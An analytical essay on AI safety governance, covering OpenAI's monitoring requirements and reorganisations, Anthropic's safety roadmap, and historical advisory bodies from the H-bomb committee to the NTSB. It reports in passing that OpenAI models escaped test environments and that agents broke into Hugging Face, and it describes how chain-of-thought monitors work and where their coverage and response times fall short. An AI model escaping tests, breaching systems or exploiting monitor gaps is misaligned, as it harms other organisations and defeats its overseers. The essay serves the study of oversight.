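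The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about wording. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), relying on the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI closed the team at the end of July and gave its subjects to senior people in existing teams. The Next Web later added OpenAI's denial and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. In *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

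Both sides therefore describe separate leaders for separate risks. They differ over whether those leaders still form a team. The practical issue is whether anyone compares the risks with one another full-time. On OpenAI's account, that person would presumably be Jain, who also runs the rest of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, now works on the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lets the head of preparedness propose changes to the company's rules, but the spokesperson's statement doesn't make clear who can do so now.

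The Next Web also gives the case for splitting such a team. A central group can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and its assessors may be far from the engineers whose systems they assess. Whoever was in charge, OpenAI did slow its work on Astra in early August. Its Preparedness Framework required this until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A written rule can evidently still apply after the team most closely associated with it changes, as long as someone still runs the tests that trigger it.

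Whichever structure is better, changing it so often disrupts safety work. Superalignment lasted about ten months and Mission Alignment about 16, so neither team existed long enough to complete a two-year project. Each reorganisation can also put an unfinished safeguard under a new manager who never agreed to it. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relays a report by Wired that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation just as those models were found to be escaping their test environments. One of Axios' sources defended the wider run of executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. That may be true of some of them, but even a weak leader's departure can leave a safeguard without a sponsor.

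### What has to follow a yes

An accepted idea first needs an owner, one named person whose job includes getting it built. Alex Turner's framework went to two senior people at Google DeepMind, and neither gave him a decision. An owner without resources can't do much, as Superalignment's history suggests.

In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The Next Web describes the promise more broadly, as 20 per cent of the company's computing power. If a company with 100 units of computing power made such a promise and then doubled its total every year, it would have 800 units after three years, and a team that received 20 units throughout would have only 2.5 per cent of the total. Superalignment reportedly never got what it was promised, and because OpenAI published no schedule, outsiders couldn't tell when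 the company had fallen behind.

Engineering time is often harder to find than money. The people who can build a monitoring tool into a training system are usually the ones who keep that system running, and their manager has already planned their time. A senior executive may need to decide which other project to delay.

The owner also needs a way to measure success without waiting for an accident, and somebody has to notice if the work lapses. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed to track its compliance better. It also lengthened the evaluation interval to six months to avoid rushed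 tests. The missed deadline is known only because somebody checked, though a sceptic could object that Anthropic responded by relaxing it.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring before the breach

Chain-of-thought monitoring at OpenAI shows how long an idea can stay half adopted. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) argued that such monitoring gave developers a valuable but fragile way to oversee their systems, and recommended that they consider how their development decisions would affect it.

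The paper had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several outside organisations. Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang were then at the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. All three later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in 2026. The OpenAI authors included two of its research leaders, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who is now its chief scientist. Most ideas have to travel up through a company to reach people that senior, but Chen and Pachocki were already co-authors of this one.

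Even so, OpenAI adopted monitoring only in part. Before the Hugging Face breach, the company concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It considered these the most dangerous activities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. Limiting coverage was a reasonable way to save computing power if OpenAI had ranked the dangers correctly. But executives had put the release schedule ahead of the two employees' emailed warning about monitoring. The leadership had accepted monitoring in principle but was in effect refusing to extend it.

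### The August 2026 requirement

On 18 August, about five weeks after the breach, OpenAI announced that it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

The new system's detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity as it writes. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

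The run now stops by default when there is doubt, and the people who want it to continue have to clear the alert. The GPT-4o testers faced the opposite default. OpenAI has also given the decision to staff on duty, much as the Navy lets a sailor on deck suspend flying. But if both half-hours run out, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and "expected to" is weaker than an automatic stop.

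OpenAI says monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used for the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model rather than training it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI told The Register it would not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing power it monitors. Monitoring would add 2 per cent to the total if the monitored work takes up a tenth of it, and 10 per cent if it takes up half. Neither figure is comparable with the 20 per cent once promised to Superalignment, which was a share of the company's whole supply at one date.

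Keeping one person from each of three teams on shift for all 168 hours of the week would also take about 13 people in total, each working 40 hours. Fewer people would be needed if they were on call at home, though they might need some of their 30 minutes to wake up and log in.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its test environments and extended the monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer and, according to its later announcement about Astra, restarted it on 28 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Many other jobs stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because a general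 pause also stops the research that might make it safe to resume.

### Designs that make reasoning harder to read

A monitor can use a model's reasoning only if the reasoning remains readable. Changes to training rewards can make it less readable, and so can new designs in which a model does more of its thinking in internal numerical states instead of words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that developers must be able to measure this property before they can preserve it. The paper proposes two inexpensive measures, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A capable language model can score both using a standard prompt.

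A company needs such scores as well as a count of the problems its monitor catches. If that count falls each month, the models may be behaving better, or their reasoning may be becoming less informative to the monitor.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the monitorability of the most advanced models was already declining. Before his dismissal, Korbak had been investigating why monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models. The letter quotes Pachocki, the chief scientist, as saying publicly that monitorability was "unfortunately trending in a negative direction" and that he wanted to prevent a race towards designs that nobody could monitor. At least in public, he and the researchers agreed about the danger.

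They may not have agreed about what the company should give up to avoid it. The Information's September article was about new designs that would supposedly be less monitorable. Korbak and colleagues said the article had undermined Balesni's attempt to negotiate an agreement between companies to limit such designs. By their account, he had worked on this with board members and senior executives and believed that senior people supported it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI and its competitors not to adopt anything that further reduced monitorability while they relied on it for safety.

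Taken literally, this would rule out a design that made reasoning slightly harder to read even if it made the model much safer in other ways. Forlini, citing research by Anthropic and others, notes that written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what a model is doing. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it. The detectors in the August system, which inspect internal activity, could make up for some lost readability, although OpenAI has not said how much. A more workable rule might set a minimum score and let someone outside the design team, like the independent technical authority the *Columbia* board wanted, grant exceptions.

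The team that chooses a new design benefits from any gain in speed or ability, while the monitoring team has to deal with most of the problems caused by unreadable reasoning. Those problems may come months later, when changing the design would mean retraining the model. Safety staff therefore need to be present when engineers choose the design, as Chen said he wanted. They also need someone to appeal to if the design team prefers the faster option, which is harder to arrange if both teams have the same boss.

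### Whether it takes an incident

OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said that the breach had underscored their urgency. Its announcement partly supports this. The company stopped its research clusters from running frontier models with code execution or tools that could reach the internet immediately after the breach, which was plainly a reaction. The requirement to monitor every use of Astra with tools followed the finding on 7 August that the model might be Critical, under a framework that OpenAI had published more than a year earlier. The broader requirement had no single trigger, and OpenAI attributed its changes to the breach, the finding and rapid progress in its research.

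Nobody outside the company can know what it would have done without the breach. Astra's test results would probably have forced it to spend more on safeguards that summer anyway. But the argument for wider monitoring had been available to its executives for months, and such monitoring became a general requirement only after models had attacked another company. The breach probably determined at least the timing of that requirement.

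Several of the safety measures described earlier were adopted after something went wrong. OpenAI began letting unsuitable behaviour block a launch after it had released a model that flattered users, and American aviation got a national reporting system after a crash that another airline's crew could have helped prevent. Before an accident, the people who want a safeguard have to prove that it is worthwhile, whereas afterwards everyone can see the harm and a manager who refuses has to explain why. The pattern looks stronger in the public record than it is, however, because companies announce what they changed after a scandal and seldom mention precautions that engineers added when nothing had gone wrong.

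The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes a similar pattern in government. People often develop a solution long before officials care about the problem, then wait for an event that makes adoption possible. OpenAI could extend its monitoring within weeks partly because it already had researchers, methods and a year of experience. A safety team whose proposal has failed might therefore benefit from keeping a working prototype. But a company that waits for such events may prepare only for accidents like the last one. Some of the harms that worry safety researchers would also leave no opportunity to learn from them.

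### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

A company can instead commit to safety goals before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, introduced in February 2026, lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic sends the unredacted version to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so many people can notice a missed date. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the original wording of each former goal, often with how confident the company was that it would succeed.

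| Goal | Target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on customer data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| First phase of a prototype high-security research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly achieved, without matching physical security |
| Automated search for weaknesses in safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
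| Upholding Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Largely met, then retired |
| Central records of critical AI development, analysed by AI | 1 January 2027 | Still open |

The automated search is the clearest success, because Anthropic had defined success in advance. The goal was for the system to find weaknesses in the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its paid bounty programme combined. Anthropic tested it on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filters. In all 24 combinations, the system matched or beat the best human submission, and it took one or two days, while the bounty programme had taken weeks or months. Anthropic set and marked the test itself, but it met the goal almost three months early, after expressing only moderate confidence that it would succeed.

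The security prototype had to compete for engineers. In May, Anthropic postponed the prototype's first phase by four and a half months to put the resources into a broader set of security improvements that it expected to bring larger benefits. That may well have been the right decision. The roadmap made the decision visible but didn't prevent the delay.

Under the constitution goal, Anthropic checked a sample of its training data and rewards against the document describing how Claude should behave. The process found nothing that existing reviews were missing, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later check on another sample also found nothing. Most companies would find it hard to drop a safeguard that sounds so responsible, and Anthropic at least compared this one with its existing reviews. Two samples can't rule out a rare problem, though, and Anthropic has not said how large they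 were. Anthropic also retired the whole goal, which left alignment as the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated target. The company says it is considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the roadmap's items are "public goals" and not commitments. Anthropic says openly that it may change them, though it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it couldn't carry it out. The public version also gives no budget or number of staff for each goal. OpenAI's promise to Superalignment stated an amount but no way of checking it, whereas Anthropic's roadmap states results and dates but no amount.

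Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to monitor their own AI development more closely. In February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic apparently set a goal of keeping central records by January 2027. OpenAI introduced its monitoring requirement within weeks of the breach, when it had a far more urgent reason to find engineers for the work.

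## What advisory bodies achieved, and why some were ignored

OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group without telling the public. Governments have taken expert advice on dangerous technologies for much longer, and in several old cases the advice, the decision and the consequences are now public. An advisory body can't decide anything, so its influence could depend on who appoints its members, which decisions leaders must bring to it, whether the public sees its advice, and whether anyone has to respond to it.

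### The hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run America's nuclear programme, and a General Advisory Committee to give it scientific advice. The President appointed the committee's nine members. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, chaired the committee. The AEC did not have to consult the committee on any particular decision, and nobody had to respond to its advice, which was secret when it concerned weapons.

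After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an "all-out" effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight members met at the end of October. They estimated that the weapon would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and that only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its size (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years, but none of them would endorse a high-priority programme.

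Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never produce the bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the President to call it wrong in principle and invite other countries to renounce it too. Oppenheimer testified that the majority had opposed the programme itself, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, though people later described the advice as opposing only a crash programme. The committee did not oppose all nuclear weapons, since the same report recommended more work on atomic weapons for tactical use and asked the AEC to study how to produce more nuclear material.

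Three of the Atomic Energy Commission's five members initially agreed with their advisers. But in a memorandum to President Truman, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners wrote that they could not make the final decision themselves. The advisory committee met again in December, and no member changed his mind. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. The advisers had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement about what the weapon would do, but most of their own report stayed secret until 1974.

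The General Advisory Committee's expertise probably helped it less than one might expect when it advised against building the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Its members knew more than anyone in the White House about whether the bomb would work, but they reported only that it probably would and that nobody could be sure without a test. Their case against building it rested on ethics and on how the Soviet Union would behave, and Truman had other advisers on both.

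It is still unclear whether they were right. York, who was closely involved as the former director of a laboratory founded to work on such weapons, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advice had been basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted would have failed, although the United States might still have lost little by waiting.

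Oppenheimer was punished for opposing the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away his security clearance after a hearing that examined his opposition at length. Later advisers almost certainly understood that unwelcome advice could lose them their clearances too.

### The Fermi reactor

The AEC also had a panel of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The AEC sent the committee applications to build reactors and kept the committee's reports internal.

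In January 1956, a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The design was much less familiar than those in earlier applications. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that the safeguards committee told the AEC there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The committee doubted that the companies could answer its questions on their schedule, and it urged the AEC to do more experiments.

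The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was under pressure to show progress because some members of Congress wanted the government to build reactors itself. In June he told a congressional hearing that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC was still deciding whether to grant a permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the safeguards committee's doubts. The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for the report, but its members refused the AEC's condition that they keep it confidential. The AEC wouldn't give the governor of Michigan a copy at all.

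The AEC's own staff were more optimistic because the companies had agreed to run tests. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue a "conditional" permit, which required the companies to resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, acknowledged that the AEC would ordinarily have wanted those answers before construction began, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. Building during the tests made some sense, but it would weaken the advisers' bargaining position every month, because a half-built reactor would be harder to refuse than one that existed only on paper.

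Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the oversight committee, then proposed to make the safeguards committee permanent by law, publish its reports on licences, and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three measures. Anderson attached them to a bill that offered reactor owners $500 million of government accident insurance on top of the $60 million they could buy privately. The AEC wanted the insurance badly enough to accept the rest, and Congress passed the bill in August 1957. The safeguards committee now had to review every application for a power reactor, and the public could read its reports unless they were classified.

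The advisers lost the argument over one reactor, but their report led to better rules for all the later ones, because a dissenting commissioner told people with power over the AEC about it and Anderson controlled something the AEC wanted. After 1957 the AEC still made the final decision, but it could no longer hide its advisers' doubts when it licensed a reactor. In 1966 the committee pushed the AEC into setting up a task force on what would happen if a reactor's core melted.

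In October of that year, part of the Fermi reactor's fuel melted after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant. The plate was a late addition that engineers had intended as a safety measure. Nobody was hurt. The advisers had said in 1956 that the evidence was insufficient, not that an accident would happen, so the accident did not prove them right.

### NASA's safety panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1967, after a fire during a ground test killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. NASA's administrator appointed the panel's members. NASA could refer plans to the panel but could launch without its opinion. The panel published its annual reports, and NASA did not have to respond to them.

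NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel made its warnings public. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as chairman, told Congress that he had never been as worried about the space shuttle's safety. In its next report, finished before the loss of *Columbia* and published in March 2003, the panel again asked for a crew escape system. House Science Committee Democrats' *NASA Needs to Heed ASAP's Call for a Shuttle Crew Escape System* (2003) quotes the panel's complaint that the shuttle programme had not committed to building one. NASA may have had good reasons, such as weight and cost, but it could leave the request open year after year without giving them.

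The *Columbia* investigators criticised the panel for its lack of influence, and in September 2003 all nine members and both consultants resigned, as FlightGlobal reported. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that the resignations would leave NASA and Congress free to reshape the panel, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003). *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003), on the website Spacetoday.net, reported that some members complained NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough. In October, a dozen former members said that NASA had dismissed or forced out panel members who argued with it, and that Congress and the White House had given the shuttle too little money to fly safely, according to the same site's *Former ASAP members criticize shuttle funding* (2003). These people had their own reputations to defend. But whether or not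 NASA removed its critics, an administrator who appoints a panel's members can usually replace them.

The next charter did little about that, because NASA's own safety office paid for the panel, at an estimated $555,000 a year, and the administrator could decide every two years whether to renew it. Congress did more in 2005 by requiring the panel to report each year to Congress as well as to NASA.

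The panel's best-known unanswered request was for an escape system. Granting it probably would not have saved *Columbia*'s crew, because the shuttle broke apart while travelling many times faster than sound.

### The duty to reply

A duty to reply requires a decision-maker to answer a recommendation, with reasons, by a set date. The decision-maker still makes the decision but can no longer reject a recommendation by ignoring it. Two American safety bodies have had such a rule for decades.

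The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't regulate anyone. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the aviation, road and railway regulators, to answer the NTSB's recommendations to the Secretary in writing within 90 days. The answer must say whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for anything it will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the reply. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary must also report to Congress every year and explain any missed deadline. A similar rule at Google DeepMind would have required its policy staff to respond to Alex Turner's framework, which they left unanswered.

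The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows that its acceptance rate stayed between 80 and 83 per cent from 1988 to 2008. In 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it closed 113 recommendations because it was satisfied with the response and 12 because it had given up on getting an acceptable one, so 90 per cent of these closures were satisfactory.

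The rate overstates how often agencies comply because it leaves out recommendations that are still open. In 2025 the NTSB closed five recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, all satisfactorily, which gave the agency a 100 percent rate for the year. But another 62 were still open with responses the NTSB considered unacceptable. Across the Transportation Department and the Coast Guard, there were 197 such recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that agencies can spend years debating whether a recommendation is worth its cost.

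The same report gives some reason to doubt that the duty to reply produces the high acceptance rate. Of the recommendations that the NTSB closed in 2025, the Transportation Department had dealt acceptably with 27 of its 33, or 82 per cent. All other recipients, including companies, states and trade associations that this law does not cover, had dealt acceptably with 86 of 92, or 93 per cent. The comparison is rough, since a regulator often has to write a new rule, whereas a company may only have to change a manual. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, for instance, investigators found that a small lock ring was missing from the controls. De Havilland Canada now tells mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they take that part of the aircraft apart. A company has little obvious reason to refuse such a request. The NTSB's success probably owes more to making specific recommendations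 after undeniable harm than to the 90-day deadline.

The NTSB's investigation of a collision over Washington shows that a reply to a recommendation may come with prompt action or with delay. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB made urgent recommendations that March, and according to the NTSB, the Secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB issued 50 more in January 2026. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that the country was no closer to closing many of the serious gaps, as quoted in WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration replied that it was reviewing how many flights may land at the airport each hour, but it won't decide on any change until after an analysis in 2027, according to The Air Current. The NTSB complained that Congress,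 which has no duty to reply, left for its August recess without agreeing on a final bill.

A stronger version of the duty applies to recommendations from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Congress created the board in 1988 to watch over safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. The President appoints its members, with the Senate's consent. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* section, the board first sends the Secretary of Energy a draft for the department's comments. It then publishes the recommendation and invites public comments. The Secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and the board can allow up to 45 more. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board can reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The Secretary must then publish a final decision with reasons, but can still reject the recommendation.

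In February 2020, the board made a recommendation about nuclear safety rules that the department was rewriting. The Secretary "partially accepted" it in June, but ExchangeMonitor's *Energy Dept. Changes to Main Nuke Safety Management Reg* (2020) reported that the department had rejected eight of its 11 parts. An AI company with a duty to reply should therefore have to answer each part separately. The board revised and reaffirmed the recommendation in June 2021, but the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy’s Final Decision and Reasoning* (2021) notes that the department had finished rewriting the rules by then. The department published its final decision that November, 21 months after the board first raised the matter. The exchange had some value because all of it was public, but it did not delay the rule-making.

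An advisory body may have to insist on a response even when the law requires one. In 2019 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had to press the Department of Energy to formally accept or reject its safety recommendations for the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019).

Deadlines of 45 or 90 days would be much too long for a launch like Astra's. A developer could instead block a launch until the person who wants it has answered the advisers in writing. Executives in a hurry would then have a reason to answer quickly.

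Meta has promised to respond publicly within 60 days to policy recommendations from its Oversight Board, which also rules on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. But Meta does not have to consult the board before it changes a policy. In January 2025, the company loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its American fact-checking programme. In April, when the new rules had been in force for three months, the board said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and asked the company to assess their effects on human rights.

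### Company councils

Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. It chose the eight members, who were to meet four times that year to discuss topics such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions, but it did not promise to consult the council on any particular decision or to respond to its advice.

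Google's council never met. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council and said it would start over. Google may have wanted a range of political opinion, a reasonable aim for a body that discusses public questions. But it had not first persuaded its own staff to accept the members, and people had little reason to defend a council that had no definite task.

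Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, got much further with the AI ethics board it set up in 2018. Axon chose the members, who came from universities, civil liberties groups and policing. The board published some of its reports, but Axon had no duty to follow or answer them. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

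In 2022 Axon consulted its advisory board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, linked to networks of surveillance cameras. This plan went far beyond the trial the board had rejected. The board objected in public, and within days nine members resigned and Smith paused the project.

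Smith thought the drones could save lives, and four board members had been willing to try them in a narrow trial, so his disagreement with the majority could have been honest. But he announced the much larger plan without giving the board time to study it, which left members able to do little except protest or leave. The board's earlier success did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition. The technology had improved in the six years since the board's original advice, but most of the people who gave that advice no longer had any part in reviewing the technology.

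In October 2025, OpenAI appointed eight specialists in fields such as psychology and child development to an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The company said it remained responsible for its own decisions, and it did not commit to publishing the council's advice or responding to it. OpenAI was then planning an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. The Wall Street Journal reported that the council's members unanimously objected in January 2026, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways past the age checks. OpenAI kept the plan at first. In March it postponed the launch and then, according to the Financial Times, shelved it indefinitely, saying that it wanted more research on the effects.

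The advisers got the result they wanted, but it isn't clear that they caused it. The Financial Times reported that staff and investors had also been uneasy, and OpenAI was cutting back on side projects at the time. The public knows of the advice only because somebody told a newspaper. If OpenAI had published the advice with a reply, outsiders could at least see which of the council's arguments the company accepted.

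### Which features went with influence

| Body | Appointed by | Must leaders consult it? | Is its advice public? | Must anyone reply? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | The President | No | No | No | Truman overruled it |
| Reactor safeguards committee, 1956 | The AEC | No | No | No | The AEC issued the permit anyway |
| The same committee after 1957 | The AEC | Yes, on every power reactor | Yes | No | The AEC could no longer hide its doubts |
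| NASA's safety panel, to 2003 | NASA's administrator | No | Yes | No | Its members resigned |
| NTSB | The President and Senate | No, it investigates accidents itself | Yes | Yes, within 90 days for the Transportation Department | Recipients accept about four in five recommendations |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The President and Senate | No, it makes its own inquiries | Yes | Yes, normally within 45 days | The department rejected most of one recommendation, with reasons |
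| Google's council, 2019 | Google | No | Google planned a summary | No | Google dissolved it before it met |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | No | Partly | No | Axon followed it on face recognition and bypassed it on drones |
| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | No | No | No | OpenAI shelved the plan two months after it objected |

Whether advisers were appointed independently seems to have mattered less than one would expect. The President and Axon each chose their own advisers, but the President rejected the General Advisory Committee's advice, while Axon followed its board's advice on face recognition. Independence should still protect advisers from dismissals like those on NASA's panel, but it doesn't ensure that anyone listens to them.

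NASA's panel published its advice every year, and that was not enough either. Publication helped when the readers included someone who could put pressure on the decision-maker. In the reactor case this was Congress, and Axon had its customers and reputation to consider. A technical memo about an AI model's reasoning might not reach such readers even if the company published it in full.

Only the reactor safeguards committee had a right to see every case, so there is little evidence on how well mandatory referral works. But the lack of it did obvious damage at Axon, where the chief executive took one proposal to the ethics board and announced a different one. An AI developer that sends its council only the questions it finds convenient will have the same problem.

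The clearest pattern is that advisers did better when they objected before the leader was committed, as with face recognition, or when they asked for something small, like the lock ring. By contrast, Strauss had accepted an invitation to the ground-breaking before the AEC voted on the permit, and Smith had announced his drones before the board could study the plan. The timing and size of a request have more to do with the advice than with the design of the body, although a company can influence the timing by consulting its advisers before it sets a launch date.

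Nine cases are far too few to separate these explanations. They also aren't a fair sample, since several are well known only because they ended in a public quarrel. An executive may also drop a plan because she expects the council to object, which leaves no record. The American government bodies also worked under elected politicians and laws that don't govern private companies.

Influence is also a poor measure of whether advice is good. If the General Advisory Committee was wrong about the Soviet Union, Truman was right to overrule it. A council that an executive always obeys may just be telling her what she wants to hear. To judge its advisers, a company would have to record their predictions, even when it followed their advice, and later compare them with what happened. The NTSB's public database provides part of such a record, since it shows who refused which recommendation and why, but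 it takes years to learn whether the refusals led to more accidents.

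## Outside assessors and auditors inside the company

Most advisory bodies can judge only what a leader decides to show them. Inside a company, managers can also soften or withhold bad news before it reaches senior leaders. A company can avoid this by letting someone who doesn't work for those managers look for problems and report directly to the board or the public.

Suppose a finding must go through three managers to reach the board, and each passes it on with probability 0.7. The board hears about 34 per cent of such findings. Adding an auditor who independently discovers half of them and reports directly to the board raises that to 67 per cent. The gain would be smaller if the auditor got all her information from the same three managers.

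### The three lines model

Many large companies, especially in finance, divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". The first line is the operating teams, who make and sell the products and are ultimately responsible for managing the risks. The second is risk and compliance staff, who advise the operating teams but also monitor and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board instead of senior management and checks whether the company's risk management works.

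In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies should have this third line too. In OpenAI's case, the first line would be the teams that train and launch models. The second would include most safety staff. It would also include the Safety Advisory Group, because the group helps executives make the decisions that an auditor would later examine.

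If a company tested whether a model could help with a cyberattack, an internal auditor would check whether the testers followed the company's framework, whether the test could have detected the danger, and whether the board received an accurate account of the result. She wouldn't normally run the test herself. Schuett thinks an internal audit team could expose practices that don't work and help the board understand the risks better. The team could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, and unlike a hotline, it could compare a complaint with the company's records.

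Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett found no study of internal audit's effects at frontier AI developers. He concedes that it adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on individuals who can recognise a bad practice. The last limit is probably severe in AI, since many of the people who could tell that an evaluation is too easy already work on evaluations at the same company or a competitor.

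### From testing models to working inside

Outside organisations have tested AI models for years, usually on the developer's terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time, which can make their results less reliable. METR (2026) reports that when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

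Some earlier reviews went further. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR interviewed key employees and read an unredacted draft critique by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. The critics' views therefore reached someone outside the company without a manager summarising them first. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

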